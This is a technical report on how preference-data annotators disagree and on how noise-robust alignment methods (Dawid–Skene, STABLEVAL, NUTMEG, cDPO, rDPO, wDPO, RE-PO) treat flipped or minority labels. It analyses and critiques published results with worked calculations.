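entropy = −(sum over the options of p · log₂ p)

For two options, entropy is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. A 4–1 vote has an entropy of 0.72 and a 3–2 vote 0.97, so prompts 3 and 4 in the running example count as almost maximally contested. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) compute entropy after weighting each vote by an estimate of the annotator's reliability. They leave out ties, arguing that a tie usually expresses indifference or uncertainty rather than opposition.

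Entropy calculated from a few votes can miss a contested item. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a panel of five will be unanimous about a third of the time.

Some models predict how a whole group would vote, and evaluators can compare that prediction with the observed votes. The most common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum over the options of p · log₂(p/q), where p is the observed share and q the predicted one. If people split 60–40, the divergence is 0.03 for a model that predicts 50–50 and 0.45 for one that predicts 90–10. The measure becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an option that somebody chose. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, and it never exceeds 1.

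Neither measure uses the order of the options, so if everyone rates an answer 5, a prediction that everyone will choose 4 scores as badly as a prediction that everyone will choose 1. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the actual ones, which is one point in the first case and four in the second. Xu and colleagues suggest using either the Kullback–Leibler or the Wasserstein measure to check whether a model reproduces the variety of human responses. Small panels distort all of these distances. For example, a model that correctly predicts an 80–20 split gets a divergence of 0.32 when the five annotators happen to vote 5–0.

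### What divides annotators

An entropy of 0.97 could come from careless voting, an ambiguous prompt or opposed tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) is the best-known attempt to tell these causes apart in preference data. It covers 10,000 preference pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, each with three to five annotators.

"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair of answers diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.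 The datasets used different response formats, which may explain the differences in their results as much as the annotators do.

The researchers then read random samples of diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
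| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Disagreements over refusals were much more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests.

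Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from annotators' errors. They report that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of disagreements. Xu and colleagues restate this finding to mean that fewer than 25% are pure annotation error. But the errors in the taxonomy are the language model's, such as an invented fact that one annotator noticed and another missed or forgave. The taxonomy has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading. Since nearly any two answers differ in length or format, a researcher looking for a sensible cause can usually find one, even when the annotator made a mistake.

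The findings about causes also rest on small samples. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them labeled 50 more from each to check their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, which is decent for a ten-way judgment. Even with 100 pairs, a frequency of 24% could be off by about eight points.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody asked the annotators why they chose as they did. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected annotators' own explanations for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. It sorted the explanations with a taxonomy and compared the result with the causes that two linguists had earlier inferred for the same kind of disagreement. Agreement between the two was low, with an alpha of only 0.30. In about 13% of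 the data, annotators who chose the same label had understood the text differently. Judging chatbot answers is a different task, but inferring annotators' reasons is unlikely to be easier there.

The rate of diverging pairs doesn't show whether disagreement comes from different preferences or from error either. If everybody had the same taste and each annotator picked the wrong answer 12% of the time, 40% of pairs would still have at least one dissenting vote with four annotators, as in MultiPref. That is close to the 39% in the real data. Zhang and colleagues have shown that reasonable people would have grounds to disagree about most of these pairs, but it is still unknown whether those grounds caused the disagreement.

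### Asking the same annotator twice

A more direct way to measure annotator noise is to ask people to judge the same item again. Few datasets allow this, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used ones, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. Because the researchers considered the slight preferences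 too unreliable, they tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

If each judgment independently departs from a person's settled view 20% of the time, two judgments will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes would match no more often than that, so at that error rate, much of the disagreement in a preference dataset could be noise. But the test had only 75 cases, and the 95% margin on the 68% is more than ten points each way, even before accounting for the fact that all the cases came from just ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Moving from a preference to a tie also counted as inconsistent, so the other 32% were not all reversals. The pairs were also unusual, because the researchers chose them for large differences in how the answers used personal memories.

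Ghafouri and colleagues found more cases in PRISM by looking for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such comparisons (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent cases with identical prompts, replies and models. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference, 14 to views formed on the spot, four to measurement faults such as inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These 44 cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PRISM's participants also scored several answers together, so the same reply may have received different scores depending on the answers beside it.

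The wording of a prompt can also affect its rating. The same team found three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

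Such inconsistency doesn't always cancel out in an average. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of that gap may arise because a person who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, removing inconsistent annotators changes the standard for what counts as harmful as well as reducing noise.

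Outside preference data, people agree with themselves more than with one another. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had six annotators rate a sample of images again after five months. Their old and new ratings correlated at 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. If 0.788 is the highest correlation that annotators' inconsistency allows, then the underlying views of two annotators correlate at about 0.85 (0.673/0.788). This rough calculation suggests that inconsistency lowers agreement more than lasting differences between people do, though the six annotators were also the most active and may not be typical.

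By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found low agreement that evidently comes from people using different standards, each of them fairly steadily. Its annotators rated how similar two model responses were, and alpha between them was only 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When the same people saw the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings were highly stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a statistical model that divides the variation in labels among items, annotators and combinations of annotators. In its case study, annotators' stable personal tendencies and consistent agreement between particular annotators mattered more than the ambiguity of the items.

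Annotators 4 and 5 in the running example look like such an alliance, but researchers need many more than four prompts to trust a pattern like this. If two of the five annotators, chosen at random, dissented on each contested prompt, the same two would dissent on both contested prompts 10% of the time.

Researchers can also ask annotators to reconsider. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another, wrote 1,933 explanations, and later reviewed their own explanations and one another's. The study found that errors are often mixed in with legitimate differences, so keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. But self-review caught only some of what other annotators considered wrong. Of 153 rejected explanations for the label "neutral", peers rejected 92 that the people who wrote them stood by.

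In this report's terms, those 92 are not annotator noise, whatever the peers thought of them. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) draws the boundary differently. It reserves "error" for things like slips of attention and counts an annotator's uncertainty as legitimate variation, even though an uncertain person may choose differently tomorrow. Repetition also can't detect every problem, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. An annotator who always reads "helpful" differently from everyone else will pass every retest.

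### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Asking every question twice is too expensive for most projects, so statisticians estimate reliability from patterns of agreement and disagreement among annotators. The standard method is the *Dawid–Skene model*, published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. It describes each annotator with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person gives each label when the true label is A, when it is B, and so on. An annotator who reports a tie whenever a choice is difficult has high numbers in the "tie" column, and one who mixes up A and B has high numbers in the cells for A labeled as B and B labeled as A.

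The true labels would be easy to estimate from the matrices, and the matrices from the true labels. As both are unknown, the method alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, usually the majority vote.
2. Fill in each annotator's confusion matrix as if the guesses were correct, and count how common each true label is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for each item.
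4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to those probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a true label t is proportional to:

(overall frequency of t) × (for each annotator, the chance of that person's vote if the truth is t, all multiplied together)

Suppose A and B are equally common. One annotator is right 90% of the time and votes A, while two others are right 60% of the time and vote B. The odds in favor of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the model gives A an 80% probability even though two of the three annotators chose B. The model can also use votes from an annotator who is nearly always wrong, by counting each one as evidence for the opposite answer.

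Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better only than nearby ones. It also assumes that annotators make errors independently of one another, given the true label. If most annotators believe the same plausible falsehood, the model labels it true and rates a careful annotator who rejects it as unreliable.

Huang and colleagues apply the method to preference pairs, with "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" as the labels, and use the estimates to train a language model. They score each annotator's reliability by averaging the diagonal cells in the matrix, where the vote matches the inferred truth.

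### Scoring systems with STABLEVAL

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to rank AI systems. They assume that each answer has a true quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. They estimate the levels and the confusion matrices by the same alternating procedure, with mild smoothing so that a few votes don't produce extreme estimates. They then use the probabilities of all the levels to calculate each answer's *expected credit*, whereas the ordinary Dawid–Skene method assigns the answer its most probable level. If the three levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and an answer has probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, its credit is 0.75. A system's score is the average credit of its answers, and they estimate its margin of error by resampling the items 1,000 times.

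The aim is a ranking of systems that doesn't depend on which annotators happened to take part. Bonagiri and colleagues measure this with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six systems form 15 pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems in one ranking lowers tau from 1 to 13/15, or 0.87. The *ranking stability* of a scoring method is the average tau between the ranking from all annotators and the rankings from random subsets of them. In the running example, X wins all four prompts by majority vote when all annotators are included. X also wins all four in seven of the ten possible three-annotator panels. The other three panels include both members of group B, and in those panels X and Y win two prompts each.

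The STABLEVAL paper offers a proof that majority voting is unstable. It claims that if a single vote decides even one item, the expected tau must be below 1. But the proof sketch adds a condition missing from that claim, that the systems' scores are close enough for one flipped item to change their order. If the gap is large, thousands of items could each be decided by one vote without affecting the ranking. The paper also argues that STABLEVAL's ranking becomes perfectly stable as the number of items grows, provided that its model is correct, including the assumption that each answer has one true quality.

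In simulations with known true labels, expected credit had a small advantage over majority vote. With five labels per answer, ranking stability was 0.991 for expected credit and 0.988 for majority vote. The ordinary Dawid–Skene method tied with expected credit to three decimals at every number of labels tested, so these simulations don't show that keeping the probabilities makes a ranking more stable. The methods differed more in how accurately they estimated the systems' scores. When 40% of the annotators were adversarial, the mean squared error (in thousandths) was 8.42 for majority vote, 5.54 for expected credit and 3.47 for Dawid–Skene. Expected credit didn't always beat majority vote on this measure, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that it did so consistently. Its error was higher than majority vote's (5.71 compared with 4.78) with three labels per answer, and many preference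 datasets have no more than that.

For four real datasets, the researchers reported how much a system's rank varied across subsets of annotators, measured as a standard deviation:

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Unanimous items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
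| QAGS (accuracy of news summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Expected credit was the most stable method on MT-Bench and the least stable on MSLR, which had only 39 answers and two annotators. On the other two datasets, the ranking never changed under any method. QAGS has three yes-or-no votes per item, so a single vote decided the roughly one-third of items that weren't unanimous. Majority vote was still perfectly stable there because the two systems' scores were far apart, at 0.744 and 0.485.

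MT-Bench is therefore the only real dataset that supports the method, and all three methods rank its six systems in the same order. Its votes also fit the model badly. Annotators compared pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled a winning answer "correct", a tied answer "partly correct" and a losing answer "incorrect". An answer that beats a weak opponent and loses to a strong one gets two conflicting labels, even if everybody agrees about both comparisons. Two labels for the same MT-Bench answer match only 53% of the time, and some of this apparent disagreement must come from the conversion. The ranking barely changed when the researchers tried six ways of converting the votes, but these differed only in how they treated ties.

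### When a minority looks unreliable

The main objection to all these models is that they define reliability as agreement with a truth inferred largely from the majority's answers. A minority with consistent but different preferences then looks careless.

This happens to Group B in the running example. If votes are coded by position, with X on the left for prompts 1 and 3, the majority's choices are left, right, left, right. The Dawid–Skene procedure starts from these choices as its estimate of the truth. Annotators 1 to 3 match them every time and get perfect confusion matrices. Annotators 4 and 5 vote left, right, right, left. They vote left half the time whether the supposed truth is left or right, so their matrices are the same as those expected from coin flips.

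In step 3, the model multiplies the probabilities of both possible truths by one half for each of these annotators, so their votes have no effect, even on the prompts where they agree with everybody else. The estimates stop changing immediately, with group A's reliability at 100%, group B's at 50%, and X certain to be the better answer on all four prompts. STABLEVAL's conversion gives the same result, apart from the slight effect of smoothing. X scores 100%, just as it would if the designers had dropped the contested prompts.

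The verdict depends only on how many people are in each group. If one member of group A had group B's tastes instead, the procedure would classify the two remaining members of group A as answering at random and would pick Y for prompts 3 and 4.

The same doubt applies to real results. In ConvAbuse, STABLEVAL estimated accuracies between 0.65 and 0.80 for seven annotators and 0.52 for the eighth, mostly because the eighth reported less abuse than the model inferred. That annotator may have been careless or may have had a higher threshold for calling something abusive, and the confusion matrix looks the same in both cases.

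Bonagiri and colleagues concede that, misapplied, such models "could obscure genuine minority perspectives", and that a stable ranking need not be fair. Stability is a weak goal by itself, since ranking systems alphabetically would also give perfectly stable results. Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection, saying that the latent preference is meant only as a statistical summary of conflicting votes, not as the one objectively correct answer. That describes the mathematics fairly, but the summary still gives group B no weight.

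Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could include additional parameters for particular annotators and items, but argue that these models would still place different kinds of votes on one scale of noise. A vote from somebody with no opinion should carry no weight, a vote that depends on wording carries some information, and a settled minority view should count in full.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a more specific remedy by giving each group its own true label. The model assumes that an annotator either reports their group's true label or "spams", voting out of personal habit regardless of the item. It estimates how often each annotator spams and what each group's true labels are. If given the members of groups A and B, it could infer that A prefers X and B prefers Y on prompts 3 and 4, and treat all five annotators as competent.

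Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models increasingly got the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered both groups' labels well. Its estimates of each annotator's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for its closest predecessor, MACE, which assumes each item has one correct label. But the simulation followed NUTMEG's assumptions, including full agreement within each group, so the method's good results are unsurprising.

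The views of small minorities remain difficult to measure. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to reach 92% accuracy on its views, but when it made up 10%, even 15 were too few. With five random labels per item, a 10% minority provides none of the labels on 59% of the items.

Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real data to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. NUTMEG's labels improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because people's views on offensiveness didn't follow the available categories of gender, age, race and education. Someone must also choose the groups in advance. If the groups are too broad, a minority within one of them again looks unreliable, but if every annotator is a separate group, no vote can count as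 a mistake.

When nobody knows the right way to group annotators, a retest is a useful check. If annotators 4 and 5 judge prompts 3 and 4 again next week and still prefer Y, it is much harder to believe that they chose at random.

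## Testing alignment methods with deliberately corrupted labels

Nobody can say for certain which labels in a real preference dataset are errors, so it is hard to tell how well a training method copes with them. Researchers get around this by adding errors of their own. The standard robustness test has four steps:

1. Choose a preference dataset and set aside part of it for testing.
2. Pick a fraction ε of the training pairs at random and flip their labels, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one.
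3. Train each alignment method on the corrupted pairs and measure its performance on the untouched test set.
4. Repeat with other values of ε and plot performance against ε.

At ε = 50% the labels carry no information, so the test is about how much performance survives before that point.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Two variants of DPO build the flip rate into training. For each pair, let L(recorded) be DPO's usual penalty given the recorded label, and L(reversed) the penalty if that label were the other way round. *Conservative DPO*, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

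cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L(recorded) + ε · L(reversed)

*Robust DPO*, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes the effect of uniform flips on average. Let L⁺ be the penalty under the true label and L⁻ the penalty under the wrong one. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the average rDPO loss is:

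{[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L⁺ + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)] · L⁻} / (1 − 2ε) = L⁺

The L⁻ terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so the rDPO loss on noisy labels is an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels. If ε is 20% and the model gives the true label a probability of 90%, for example, L⁺ is 0.105 and L⁻ is 2.303. The rDPO loss is then −0.627 when the recorded label is right and 3.035 when it is wrong. It averages 0.105, the same as the loss on clean labels, whereas plain DPO's loss would average 0.545.

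rDPO's loss varies more from pair to pair than DPO's. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that when a fraction ε of labels is flipped, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

The cDPO and rDPO corrections mainly change how confident the model becomes. If everyone prefers answer a but 20% of labels are flipped, plain DPO with unlimited data learns that people choose a 80% of the time. cDPO learns 68%, and rDPO moves toward 100%. All three still rank a first. But in DPO, greater confidence also means a larger shift away from the starting model, so the corrections also affect the answers users see.

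Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote continuations of review openings, and the true preference in each pair was for the continuation that a sentiment classifier scored as more positive. The researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 remaining pairs, and trained on that set. The final average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, compared with 0.99 for plain DPO on clean labels. This setting was ideal for rDPO because the flips were uniform and the near-ties had been removed.

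Results are mixed when no flips are added and the only errors are those already in the dataset. On a safety dataset, *wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a win rate of 82% for rDPO and 69% for DPO with Llama-3-8B. On general requests, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 35% for rDPO and 43% for DPO with a Llama model of the same size. The "Robust DPO" in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) is a different method from rDPO and lowers the estimated scores of answers with few comparisons.

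### When the assumed rate is wrong

rDPO's proof assumes that developers know ε, which is true only when they flipped the labels themselves. If the true rate is ε and they assume ε′, the same calculation gives:

average rDPO loss = [(1 − ε − ε′) · L⁺ + (ε − ε′) · L⁻] / (1 − 2ε′)

If the assumed flip rate is too low, the correction removes only part of the bias. When 20% of labels are flipped but the assumed rate is 10%, training pushes the model toward a probability of 87.5%, compared with 80% without correction and a true value of 100%.

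An assumed rate that is too high causes a worse problem, because the weight on L⁻ becomes negative. With 10% flips and an assumed rate of 30%, the average loss is 1.5 · L⁺ − 0.5 · L⁻. Since L⁻ grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of the true label, the loss has no minimum. Training can keep lowering it by pushing the model further from its starting version, long after the model has learned which answer people prefer. cDPO is safer because the same error only makes the model underconfident.

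Developers can choose ε by trial and error, but the value that works best is not necessarily the labels' error rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on Anthropic's HH dataset and got the best results with 10%. Yet *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in that dataset are noise.

Existing label errors also make the horizontal axis of a robustness plot inaccurate, because it shows only the errors researchers added. If 25% of labels are already wrong, the point marked "0%" has an error rate of 25%. Flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the total only to 35%, because some flips correct existing errors.

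### Reading a robustness curve

*Winsorized DPO*, or wDPO, doesn't need an assumed flip rate. Its name comes from winsorizing, a statistical technique that pulls extreme values in toward a limit. Liu and colleagues designed it to treat two kinds of troublesome pair differently:

- After the first 30% of training, wDPO finds the few pairs in each training batch whose labels most strongly contradict the model. It treats these labels as probably reversed and mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label.
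- It then takes the pairs whose losses are still among the highest 30% in the batch and pulls those losses down toward the cutoff. This limits the influence of ambiguous pairs.

The researchers ran a flip test, which deliberately reverses some preference labels, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. They used the small model Pythia-2.8B, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. The untrained model had a win rate of 40.2%. Dr.DPO, one of the methods they compared, trains against a pessimistic reweighting of the data.

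| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Points lost | Share of gain over untrained model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 2.4 | 40% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 2.6 | 50% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 3.6 | 44% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 4.5 | 74% |
| wDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 4.8 | 76% |

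Liu and colleagues conclude that wDPO degrades more gracefully than the other methods, but that depends on the measure. wDPO has the highest win rate throughout but also loses the most points. Plain DPO loses the fewest, mostly because it had gained only four points to begin with. The last column is the fairest comparison, and by that measure wDPO holds up well, though barely better than Dr.DPO.

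wDPO led plain DPO by 15.7 points with no added flips and by 13.3 points with 30% flips, so most of its advantage is unrelated to the added flips. It may cope better with errors already in the dataset, or it may suit this task better. Plain DPO improved slightly at 10% flips, which suggests that one-point differences are due to chance.

### Why some datasets tolerate flips

Plain DPO can survive many uniform flips because they tend to cancel out across similar pairs. Im and Li worked out how much data this takes. They represent each prompt as a point in the language model's internal space, where prompts that call for opposite choices form two clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart, ordinary training for a limited number of steps keeps the error rate near zero for flip rates up to:

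ε = 1/2 − constant · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

N is the number of training pairs, and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. More data moves the limit closer to 50%. When the clusters are loose, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising the share of flipped labels, ε, from 10% to 40% therefore requires about 16 times as much data. The result covers DPO and several related methods.

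Im and Li checked the theory with two sets of test statements from Anthropic, one about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that can't communicate) and the other about a desire to remove safety precautions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the centers of the two clusters were 18.3 units apart for the first set and 5.1 for the second. As predicted, accuracy began to fall steadily at a much lower flip rate on the second set than on the first. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters further and was more robust, and a smaller model did worse on both counts.

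These tasks are much simpler than judging open-ended answers, because the model only has to sort statements into two kinds. Still, the results suggest caution about flip tests in general, because a method's curve also depends on the dataset and the base model. A method that tolerates 30% flipped labels on one dataset may fail at 10% on another.

### Errors in the test labels

The flips so far affected only training labels, but real test sets contain errors too. These don't change the model; they change its measured accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is a and each test label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the model's mistakes, the model matches the recorded label in two cases. Either both are right, with probability a(1 − ε), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)ε. So:

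observed accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + a(1 − 2ε)

When 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap between the last two models shrinks from 10 points to 6, a factor of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the label error rate.

A smaller gap takes more items to detect. If each model answers its own random sample of items, researchers who want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference need about 200 items per model with clean labels and about 900 when 20% of labels are wrong. Evaluators who know the error rate ε can recover the true accuracy as (observed − ε)/(1 − 2ε), but this correction widens the gap and the margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of items needed.

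All of this depends on the label errors being independent of the models' mistakes. Suppose annotators wrongly prefer a fluent falsehood on 20% of items, and one model has learned exactly the same mistakes. Its true accuracy is 80%, but its observed accuracy is 100%. A better model with a true accuracy of 90% and unrelated mistakes has an observed accuracy of 74%. A model can easily learn the annotators' mistakes when researchers split one dataset into training and test sets, because the same annotators labeled both.

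The correction would also be a mistake if the 20% were people who really prefer the other answer, because the uncorrected 74% would then be how often the model's choice matches what a random person wants.

### Cleaning the data before training

Developers can also leave the training method alone and try to remove the errors first. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 ways of doing this in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods fall into three families:

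- **Automated judge (two methods).** GPT-4o scores both answers, and a label is suspect if the rejected answer scores higher.
- **Reward models (six methods).** Some train reward models on the dataset itself and suspect the labels that fit them worst. Others ask six public reward models to vote, and suspect a label if all six, or more than half, disagree with it.
- **Rules of thumb (five methods).** These keep complex or varied prompts, or use measures of how much a prompt helps a language model to predict the answer.

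Most methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. Yeh and Li applied all 13 to Anthropic's HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each result. They then scored the trained models' answers with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods:

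| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Automated judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Majority of reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs that most of the reward models disagreed with was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in most tests with other training methods and base models. Removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To find out why, the researchers read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is clearly better, so flipping the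 label doesn't help.

The benchmark's other metric is the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the model trained on the original data. It is a poor guide to whether cleaning helped, because two identical models would tie every time and score 100%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates above 50%, although ten lowered the average reward.

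The average reward doesn't show whether the removed labels were errors. The winning method deletes human judgments that most reward models disagree with, and another reward model then scores the result. If reward models share a preference that some people don't, the method deletes those people's judgments and the evaluation counts this as an improvement. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they can't measure how many errors each method catches or how many good labels it discards.

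### Weighting real annotators

Cao and colleagues went beyond artificially flipped labels by training on MultiPref, which identifies the 227 people who labeled its training data. Their method, RE-PO, assumes that each pair has one correct preference and that annotator k reports it with probability η_k. Like Dawid–Skene estimation, it alternates between estimating which labels are correct and how reliable each annotator is. Unlike Dawid–Skene, it checks each label against the language model being trained instead of other people's votes, so it works even with one vote per pair.

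If p is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded preference, the chance that the label is correct is:

w = p · η_k / [p · η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)]

Training then uses w · L(recorded) + (1 − w) · L(reversed), and η_k becomes the average w of that annotator's labels. For an annotator with 90% reliability, a label to which the model gives a 30% probability still gets a weight of 0.79. If the model gives the label a 5% probability, the weight drops to 0.32, and training mostly favors the reversed label.

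Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled score, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different automated judge.

The MultiPref comparison doesn't show how much of this came from telling annotators apart, because it includes only DPO with and without RE-PO, not a version that ignores who cast each vote. In other experiments, Cao and colleagues had no annotator identities and treated all labels as one person's, but RE-PO still raised Mistral-7B's score from 28.5 to 35.5. The size of that gain depended on tuning. When the researchers changed the initial reliability from 90% to 55%, 75% or 99%, the score was only about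 31.

RE-PO rates most MultiPref annotators as almost fully reliable and a minority as much less reliable. Cao and colleagues describe this minority as noisy annotators. To verify the estimates, they had added random errors to copies of a dataset and confirmed that RE-PO recovered the error rates. This shows that RE-PO can detect carelessness, but not that everyone it rates as unreliable is careless.

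### Flipped labels and people who disagree

The same overall rate of dissenting labels can come from very different situations:

| Type of noise | One way to get 20% dissenting labels | What should happen to those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | Every label has a 20% chance of being wrong | Training should discount them |
| Flips on near-ties | 40% of pairs are near-ties, which annotators decide by coin toss | It hardly matters |
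| Annotator-specific noise | Two of five annotators always choose at random | Training should give those two less weight |
| Other preferences | Two of five annotators prefer the other answer on half of the prompts | They should count in full |

Flips on near-ties are the least harmful, since users lose little when the worse of two nearly equal answers is chosen. Im and Li modeled this kind of noise by dividing the gap between two answers' scores by a number ω before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. Raising ω from 1 to 2 increases the error rate from 45% to 48% for a gap of 0.2, and from 2% to 12% for a gap of 4. Their theoretical and experimental results were much the same as those for uniform flips.

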